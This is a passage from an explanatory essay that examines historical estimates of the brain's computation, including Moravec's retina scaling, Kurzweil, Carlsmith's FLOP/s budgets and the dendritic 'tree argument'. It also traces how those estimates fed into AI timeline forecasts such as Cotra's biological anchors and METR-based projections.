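If the brain has 10 watts available for this, it can make at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle converted jumps into synapse operations by estimating the average distance between synapses. People can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synaptic delays of a millisecond each. In that time, the signal travels about 100 millimeters from the eye to the back of the brain. Merkle concluded that a signal passes about one synapse per millimeter, so the brain can perform about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

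The conversion follows a single chain of neurons and ignores the branches of their axons. A spike spreads into all the branches and can reach thousands of synapses, many much less than a millimeter apart. The limit on synaptic events could therefore be considerably higher than Merkle's figure. Even an exact limit would not determine how much computation takes place when a signal reaches a dendrite.

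### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec found a way to avoid estimating the cost of a neuron. He had used the method in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains it step by step:

1. About a million fibers carry the retina's output to the brain, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million.
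3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the whole brain should need about 10^14 instructions per second.

Dividing by 10^11 neurons gives 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He meant efficient programs that would do the work of groups of about 1,000 neurons without simulating each one.

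This method automatically accounts for dendrites in the retina itself. Koch, Poggio and Torre had proposed that the dendrites of some retinal cells help to detect the direction of movement. If a program detects movement as well as the retina does, its instruction count already covers whatever the dendrites contribute. The program uses point neurons only if the programmer chooses to include them.

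Scaling from the retina to the brain is the uncertain step. Moravec put the retina at 10^8 neurons and the brain at 10^11, a ratio of only 1,000. If he had scaled by number of cells instead of by volume, he would have got 10^12 rather than 10^14. Merkle did scale by number of cells, using 10^10 to 10^12 cells for the brain. He also assumed that each output cell in the retina performs 100 additions 100 times per second, which made his estimate for the retina ten times Moravec's. His result for the brain was 10^12 to 10^14, which he considered in good agreement with Moravec's, although the two had used different numbers for both the retina and the scaling.

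The scaling also assumes that a piece of cortex does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. If a pyramidal cell with 30,000 synapses does more with its dendrites than a typical retinal cell, the total is too low. Bostrom thought it more likely that the cortex has more redundancy than the retina, which would make the total too high. Detecting edges is a relatively simple task, and he expected evolution to have made it more efficient than higher thought.

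Moravec still used synapses to estimate the brain's memory. He assumed that each of 10^14 synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 10^14 bytes. Computers had long been built with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. His estimates of the brain's memory and speed, 10^14 bytes and 10^14 instructions per second, fit that ratio, and he took this as support for both. But one byte per synapse was a guess, and it treats each synapse as a single stored number.

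Kurzweil collected similar estimates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Carlsmith describes an estimate of 10^14 calculations per second, based on Lloyd Watts's work on how the brain locates sounds, and another of 10^15, based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The simulation represented 10,000 neurons and took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied this by 10^11 neurons. But most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each, so the average per neuron may be far too low for a cortical cell with thousands of inputs.

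### What dendrites would add

Bostrom considered dendrites in a note to his 1998 estimate. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and he thought a simulation might need steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10, which would make his estimate ten times as large. He left the estimate unchanged because he believed the other numbers in it were already too high. The note does not consider whether neighboring synapses on a branch might cooperate.

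Bostrom was also not worried about errors in the estimates because he expected computer speeds to double every 12 to 18 months, so a tenfold error would shift his forecast by only three to five years. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold error would shift it by 10 to 15 years. He predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach Moravec's 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and his own 10^17 between about 2015 and 2024. They passed those speeds in 2005 and 2018. These dates confirmed Bostrom's extrapolation of hardware speeds but did not test the estimates for the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) similarly predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s.

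In 2005, Kurzweil allowed for much more computation per signal. He again started from 10^14 connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, which give roughly 10^16 signals per second. As Carlsmith explains, Kurzweil then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture nonlinear interactions in the dendrites, for a total of 10^19 calculations per second. This was an upper estimate for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's personality. For a machine that only had to match the functions of the brain's regions, he used the lower figures based on hearing and the cerebellum.

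An estimate can also account for dendrites by counting the operations in each branch, instead of multiplying by 1,000. Suppose that a cell has 30,000 synapses, each active ten times per second, and 25 branches that can spike independently, as in the model by Eyal and colleagues. Adding up the synaptic inputs takes 300,000 operations per second. Updating each branch's total and checking its threshold every millisecond, at ten operations per check, takes another 250,000. The number of operations doesn't quite double, because each synapse still adds its input only once, to its own branch instead of to the soma. The number of units rises from 1 to 26, the soma and its 25 branches.

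Kurzweil's larger factor came from simulations of neurons. A detailed compartmental model has to update every compartment at very short time steps, even when the detail doesn't affect the cell's output. The computation needed to simulate a dendrite is therefore a rough upper limit on the computation needed to reproduce its function in the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave separate estimates for different levels of detail instead of choosing one. Their subject was emulation, which means copying a particular brain closely enough for the copy to work the same way. According to Carlsmith, the estimates run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons to 10^43 for the random behavior of single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels that participants in a workshop on emulation considered most plausible,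 along with the earliest year in which a million dollars might buy enough computing power:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | With a supercomputer | With commodity computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome (the cell's small molecules) | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

Dendritic spikes depend on local voltages and channels, which the electrophysiology level represents. Simulating the brain at that level takes 10,000 times as much computing power as simulating it as a spiking network, and delays the supercomputer date by 14 years. But a model can include dendritic spikes without simulating the channels, as the Dendrify software later did. A model that gives each cell 25 branch thresholds would also need far less computing power than the electrophysiology level, and the table has no row for either kind of model.

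Carlsmith also cautions that the people who came to a workshop on emulation were probably not typical of neuroscientists, and that the figure for a spiking network seems inconsistent with the method behind the other levels. With 10^15 elements, 10 operations per element per time step and 1,000 time steps per second, it should be 10^19 operations per second.

The range from 10^15 to 10^43 is so wide because the estimate at each level is an answer to a different question. Other researchers in this period also got larger totals by counting smaller parts, though a large number of parts is not evidence that the brain computes with all of them. Carlsmith cites Paul Thagard, who counted proteins and got 10^21 calculations per second in 2002, and Jack Tuszynski, who got 10^21 FLOP/s in 2006 from the possible states of microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells.

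### Did these authors assume a point neuron?

Most of these estimates count one operation per synaptic signal, which suggests that they were based on a model of the neuron as a weighted sum with a threshold, but the texts only partly support this inference.

In his 2012 foreword, Kurzweil says that von Neumann described neurons this way. In the book itself, a neuron counts simultaneous, unweighted pulses and compares the number with a threshold. Von Neumann comes closest to describing a weight when he discusses memory and suggests that frequent use of a connection might make it easier to stimulate the cell by that path. He proposed counting synapses because he doubted that a neuron was a simple threshold unit.

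Merkle gave no rule for how a neuron combines its inputs. His references include neuroscience textbooks and a book on ion channels, but no work on artificial neural networks. Three months later, in a report for Xerox called *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), he wrote that modelers would need to identify "spiking versus non-spiking regions in a dendritic tree", and suggested staining the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin to find these regions. So Merkle knew in the year he counted synapses that dendrites could spike. He introduced the synapse operation as one possible unit because the usual measures of computer speed did not seem to fit the brain. He more likely counted synapses because textbooks gave their number and firing rate than because he believed neurons only add.

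Mead wrote that when current enters an electrical node at any location, "it all ends up as charge on the node", and he applied this to nervous tissue as well as to silicon. Applied to a whole neuron, this assumes that an input's position doesn't matter. But the artificial retina he described in the same paper used a network of resistors in which an input has less effect the farther away it is, much as in a passive dendrite. He knew that position could matter but left it out of a rough comparison of energy use.

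Bostrom came closest to defending the point neuron. He thought it a good bet that a simulation could replace neurons with "simple standardized elements", though he admitted that nobody knew how much of their detail was essential. He argued that an intelligent network could probably work with many different kinds of unit. This claim is about what intelligence requires, so it could be true even if real neurons are much more complicated. It does not show that a network of simple units would need only one unit per neuron.

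Kurzweil seems to have moved from one calculation per connection in 1999 to a thousand in 2005, though the two figures served different purposes. In the 2012 foreword, he wrote that scientists had more sophisticated models of how neurons combine their inputs, but the basic idea of analog processing in the dendrites had held up. He again used 10^16 operations per second, which he called one of the more conservative estimates for simulating the brain's functions.

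Authors who count synapses commit to a point neuron only when they treat a synaptic signal as equal to one computer operation. Kurzweil did this to predict when $1,000 would buy enough hardware to match a brain, and Bostrom did nearly the same when he compared his total with the speed of supercomputers. Merkle distinguished synapse operations from the additions in his retina estimate and considered the additions more powerful. But his conclusion puts both into one range, from 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, so quoting only the range loses the distinction.

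## Brain estimates and AI forecasts since 2015

In a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with deep learning, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers calculated that the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second. He included dendrites in this lower estimate, whereas Kurzweil's allowance for them of 1,000 calculations per signal was part of an upper estimate. Dettmers concluded that a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence grows beyond human control and understanding, was unlikely this century.

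### A lower bound of 10^21

Dettmers argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron about as complex as a small convolutional network. He cited the recordings that Smith and colleagues had made in mouse visual cortex two years earlier. His total for the whole brain is a product of seven numbers:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 updates per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 time steps × 50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps ≈ 1.1 × 10^21

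The time steps represent the lingering effect of earlier input. He called the result a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation, glial cells and much else.

To turn this into a date, he started from the fastest supercomputer of the time, which ran at 5.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s on HPCG, a benchmark meant to resemble practical work. That speed would have to double 21 times. He gave 2037 as the date if Moore's law continued, 2053 at the average pace of the previous 60 years, and 2078 if speeds doubled only every three years. He thought a date after 2080 was most realistic. The 2037 date requires speeds to double about once a year, which is faster than the usual versions of Moore's law.

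Readers objected to multiplying synapses by branches. This multiplication is correct for a convolutional layer, whose filter is applied to every part of the input, but a dendritic branch receives input only through its own synapses. The next table uses Dettmers's numbers for neurons, synapses and branches and changes the counting method one step at a time.

| Method of counting | Operations per neuron per update | Whole brain, per second |
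|---|---|---|
| Every synapse with every branch | 62,500,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Each synapse only on its own branch | 51,250 | 9 × 10^17 |
| A running total instead of five stored time steps | 10,250 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Synapses cost something only when a spike arrives, once per second | 300 | 5 × 10^15 |

The first change lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000, even though every neuron still has 250 branches. Most of the 10^21 therefore comes from the assumption that any synapse can interact with any branch, and there is little evidence for that assumption.

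Dettmers had anticipated a different objection, that better algorithms might need less computation than the brain. He called this arrogant because nobody knew how the brain learns, and argued that evolution had heavily optimized the brain because it uses so much energy. In later replies to comments, he wrote that human-level AI would take at least a century, and by 2021 he believed it was physically impossible on classical computers.

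His forecast for the benchmark has held up well. The supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG in 2025, 30 times the 2015 record, which means speeds had doubled about every two years. At that pace, 10^21 would arrive in the late 2050s. But he wrongly expected deep learning to run even less efficiently than HPCG, because it needs so much communication between chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, the chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10^15 low-precision operations per second each. At that efficiency, a cluster of 100,000 such chips, which the company xAI was operating by the end of that year, could do about 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second.

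AI systems that write complex software and prove new theorems run on far less than a whole cluster. This undermines the use of 10^21 as a requirement for AI, though it doesn't show that the number is too high for a simulation of the brain.

### Carlsmith's two budgets

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in a bridge. If a bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build another like it, but a better design might need far fewer.

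His main method estimates the computation for synapses separately from the computation that determines whether a cell fires. For synapses, he multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The firing rates are low because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

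Carlsmith then allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. One FLOP is enough to add a synaptic weight to a voltage. The upper figure of 100 covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for computing how a synapse's effect rises and fades, and leaves some margin for unknowns. Carlsmith's estimate for synaptic computation is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Firing decisions can take as much computation as synapses, even though the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. A synapse in this scheme requires computation only when a spike arrives, while a model neuron's voltage may need checking 1,000 times per second or more. For 10^11 neurons, computing a simple threshold-like function every 10 milliseconds takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 120 FLOPs per neuron for each tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A deep network trained to imitate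 a detailed model of one cortical cell would take about 10^21 FLOP/s if used for every neuron. Carlsmith gave that result little weight on its own and used 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synapses.

Both models that set this range are point neurons. The upper end could still accommodate dendrites, because it assumes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, which a modeler could use to simulate branches instead of ion channels at the soma.

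### The tree argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested that dendrites should add little to estimates of the brain's computation. Each branch applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its own inputs, but because the branches form a tree, the cell still sums each input only once.

In Carlsmith's example, a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition costs 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function costs 10. A point neuron then takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, the cost is:

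10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two terms are for summing the ten branches at the soma and applying the final nonlinearity. Each branch adds 11 FLOPs, so ten branches raise the total by 11%. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would be 12,010 FLOPs, about 12 times the original.

Adding more layers of branching does not remove this limit. Each join between branches reduces the number of separate signals by at least one, so there can be at most 999 joins between 1,000 inputs and the soma. If each join has one nonlinear function, there cannot be more nonlinear functions than inputs.

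The argument depends on three premises. First, the function on each branch must take little computation, and a signal must not pass through a long series of these functions between joins. Second, any detailed influence between branches must pass through the tree. Third, the point neuron used for comparison must use 1 FLOP per input per time step.

The physiology mostly supports the premise about communication between branches. The bursts that Larkum and colleagues found depend on a signal from the axon back to the dendrites, but the same spike goes to every branch it reaches, so a model can represent it with about one extra operation per branch. Li and colleagues added corrections to the point neuron for interactions between synapses. They found strong interactions mainly within a branch, so the corrections are less of a problem than if every pair of synapses needed its own term. If those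 interactions had equal strength, a model could multiply the branch's total excitation by its total inhibition instead of computing each pair separately.

The premise about time steps conflicts with Carlsmith's own synaptic budget, as he points out. With one spike per second at each of 1,000 synapses, a neuron receives only one spike per millisecond on average. A point neuron checked every millisecond then needs 11 FLOPs per check, 1 for the addition and 10 for the threshold. If every branch is also checked each millisecond, a neuron with 100 branches needs 1,111 FLOPs and one with 1,000 branches needs about 11,000. Dendrites could thus increase the FLOPs required by a factor of 100 or 1,000, although the tree is the same.

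For the pyramidal cell of Eyal and colleagues, with its 30,000 synapses and 25 branches, the increase is smaller. It depends on how busy the synapses are:

| Spikes per synapse per second | Point neuron, FLOP/s | With 25 branches, FLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310,000 | 585,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 315,000 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 288,000 | 22 |

The branches matter more in relative terms at lower firing rates, but the branched cell never needs more than about half of the 1.2 million FLOP/s in the upper budget.

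A program can also avoid most of the checks, because the voltage in a quiet branch usually returns toward rest predictably and a single calculation can update it when the next spike arrives. Each spike then triggers at most one check on its branch and one at the soma, which keeps the computation per spike close to the limit from the tree argument. This works less well during a dendritic spike, when the voltage keeps changing without new input. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a model might collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its output spikes at once.

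### Where the experts disagreed

Chris Eliasmith, who builds large simulations of the brain, thought that neurons probably have nonlinear dendrites. His models of attention needed more neurons than seemed realistic, and such dendrites would have reduced the number considerably, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith*. He expected nonlinear dendrites to increase the computation required by perhaps a factor of two. But a network might need fewer of these neurons, which would counteract the increase.

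Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, found the tree argument consistent with his own view but wanted a more precise version. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he gave a best guess of 10 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, for reasons that had more to do with synapses than with dendrites. A synapse might adjust its effect according to recent spikes, chemical signals and the time since the last backpropagating spike, and so have dozens of states. He would find thousands of FLOPs per event very strange, because a synapse has room for only a limited number of noisy mechanisms. He also noted that the deep-network result might conflict with the tree argument, and wanted to know how hard anyone had looked for a smaller network.

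Shaul Druckmann, a Stanford neurobiologist, told Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* that he was not reassured by models that treat dendrites as small layered networks. He doubted that even the usual compartmental models capture everything a neuron does. If he is right, a simple network that reproduces a compartmental model may still fail to reproduce the neuron.

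Stephen Larson was also skeptical of very simple neuron models. He co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson*, no model had yet reproduced even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Larson recommended planning for the most demanding case until somebody shows that a simplification works. Marblestone, by contrast, thought the difficulty was finding the right values for the model, and saw no reason why an animal that swims around looking for food would need huge amounts of computation.

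Carlsmith noticed that much of the disagreement came from where people put the burden of proof. Some began with a simple model that had worked and asked for evidence that it needed more detail, while others began with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that they could leave something out. Since nobody can record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain, neither group can easily satisfy the other. Carlsmith also warned that his interviewees were not a representative sample and may have leaned toward low estimates.

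He ended up thinking it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He also gave probabilities for a model that has a counterpart for every neuron and synapse:

| FLOP/s needed for the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| above 10^21 | 5% |

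He thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. On these numbers, Dettmers's lower bound is close to the top of the plausible range.

### From the brain to a training run

Having enough hardware to run a system isn't enough to create it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra based her forecast in the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) on the computation needed for training. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

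Her main calculation had five steps:

1. Take 10^15 FLOP/s as a central estimate for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work.
2. Multiply by ten, because early AI designs would probably be less efficient than the brain.
3. Work out how many parameters a network of that size would have. Her central figure was about 3 × 10^14.
4. Estimate how many training examples such a network needs. She assumed that the number grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, based on experiments with smaller networks.
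5. Multiply by the time it takes to find out whether the system did well on one example, which could be anything from seconds to years.

The product is the computation needed for training. Cotra combined several versions of this estimate with other approaches, added forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

She derived the parameter count in her third step from machine learning, by assuming that the ratio of computation to parameters would be similar to that in existing networks. The count looks like a number of synapses because it falls between 10^14 and 10^15. Synapse counts and dendrites would therefore affect her result only by changing the FLOP/s estimate for the brain. The tenfold allowance in the second step is for inefficient AI, not for anything a neuron does.

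The calculation magnifies errors in the FLOP/s estimate. If active dendrites made the brain's computation ten times as large, the network would also have ten times as many parameters and need 10^0.8 (about 6.3) times as many training examples. Training would then take about 63 times as much computation. If computers and algorithms each become twice as efficient every two and a half years, roughly as Cotra assumed, this would delay the forecast date by seven or eight years. The worst case of the tree argument, a factor of 1,000, would increase training computation about 250,000 times and delay the date by more than 20 years.

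When the deep-network study of a cortical cell came out, some readers proposed multiplying Cotra's numbers by 1,000 because the network had about 1,000 units. Others replied that her forecast used the brain as an example of how much computation intelligence takes and did not assume that engineers would simulate neurons. Most of the computation in her estimate came from synapses rather than cells.

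Another of Cotra's approaches multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds in about 30 years of life, giving 10^24 FLOPs before any allowance for less efficient learning. Google's language model PaLM passed that level in 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs at roughly 6 per parameter per token. PaLM was not transformative, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. That year Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI could be transformative without being able to do everything people do.

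### Synapses and parameters

People who compare brains with language models in public usually compare synapses with parameters, not FLOP/s. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, did so in several interviews after he left Google in 2023. He said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation might therefore be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

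Other people use the same ratio to argue that language models must grow a hundredfold before they can match a person. They assume that ability depends on the number of connections. Hinton assumes that a connection in the brain and a connection in a model can store similar amounts, and he compares how well the brain and the model use them. The ratio alone does not support either argument.

Hinton's comparison also doesn't account for how much language people and models learn from. A person who heard 150 words per minute, 16 hours a day, for 60 years would hear about 3 billion words. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 5,000 times as many. The extra data could explain much of the difference in knowledge even if the brain had the better algorithm. The brain also uses its synapses for seeing, moving and many other functions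 that the comparison doesn't cover.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 100 to 1,000 times as many. This ratio doesn't measure how far the model is from human ability, partly because the brain has no obvious way to share weights as a transformer does.

Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, at about 2 FLOPs per parameter. If it writes 100 tokens per second, far faster than most people write, most of its computation takes about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is below the 10^13 FLOP/s at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range and below almost all other estimates for the brain, although the model can write software and answer expert questions.

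A forecaster who matches AI to the brain by memory will estimate that it needs far more hardware than one who matches it by operations. Carlsmith compared the two using the V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s and holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes. Ten V100s would supply his central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but if each synapse stores one byte, storing them all would take 3,000 to 30,000 chips.

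### What active dendrites change

The equivalence that active dendrites affect most is counting one neuron as one unit. The cell that Eyal and colleagues studied would count as as many as 26 units. One neuroscientist told Carlsmith that he recalled estimates by Bartlett Mel of about five subunits per cell. But for lifelike input, Ujfalussy and colleagues could predict most of the voltage in one cortical cell's soma with a single unit. A factor between 1 and 26 matters when comparing the brain's 86 billion neurons with the number of units in a network, but it hardly affects Cotra's forecast, which doesn't use the number of neurons in this way.

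Counting one synapse as one parameter is more robust. Giving each of the 25 branches an adjustable threshold adds 25 parameters to a cell that already has 30,000, an increase of less than 0.1%. But a synapse's position also carries information if learning can determine which branch it ends up on. Choosing one of 25 branches takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Measurements from 2015 that Carlsmith cites suggest that a synapse's size stores at least 4.7 bits. Position could therefore roughly double the information per synapse without changing the number of synapses. It would add less in practice, because an axon passes close to only some of a cell's branches.

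The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels as it learns. A cell has many more channels than synapses. If learning could set the channels in each small stretch of dendrite separately, the number of synapses would be a poor guide to the number of parameters. There is little evidence so far about how finely learning can adjust the channels, because they are very hard to measure in a living cell.

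How much dendritic branches add to the computation per spike arriving at a synapse depends on the program. The pyramidal cell's 25 branches add less than 1% to the computation for a point neuron that processes every input at every step. If the program skips silent synapses but checks every branch each millisecond, the branches multiply the computation by about 8, at one spike per second. Only a cell with hundreds of independent branches, checked that often, would reach a factor of 100 or more. That is unlikely, because Wybo and colleagues calculated that cells have far fewer independent compartments than branches.

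A factor of 8 is small compared with the other uncertainties. Carlsmith's estimate of the number of synaptic events spans a factor of 100, and his estimate of the computation each event requires spans another factor of 100. Better measurements of firing rates could narrow the range at least as much as a better model of dendrites.

### Forecasts based on measured progress

Several prominent forecasts from 2025 no longer start from the brain. In March, the research organization METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

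Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues used this trend in *AI 2027*, a scenario published the following month. They used two methods to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. The first extended METR's trend, and the second started from a benchmark and estimated how long it would take to close the remaining gaps. At the end of December 2025, their organization, the AI Futures Project, released a forecasting model that also starts from METR's measurements and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

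Neither method of forecasting when a superhuman programmer will arrive uses a count of neurons or synapses, so a mistake about dendrites cannot change the predicted date. The only human measurement in these forecasts is how long people take to do a task. The uncertainty is now about tasks rather than neurons. A trend in software might not carry over to work that is harder to specify or grade, and a six-year trend could speed up or slow down.

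Carlsmith had already seen the limits of his approach in 2020. He wrote that it doesn't matter for a forecast whether an AI system resembles the brain. He thought the most relevant number would be the FLOP/s used by the first systems that people build to do these tasks, and that comparisons with working AI systems were a better guide to it than models of neurons.
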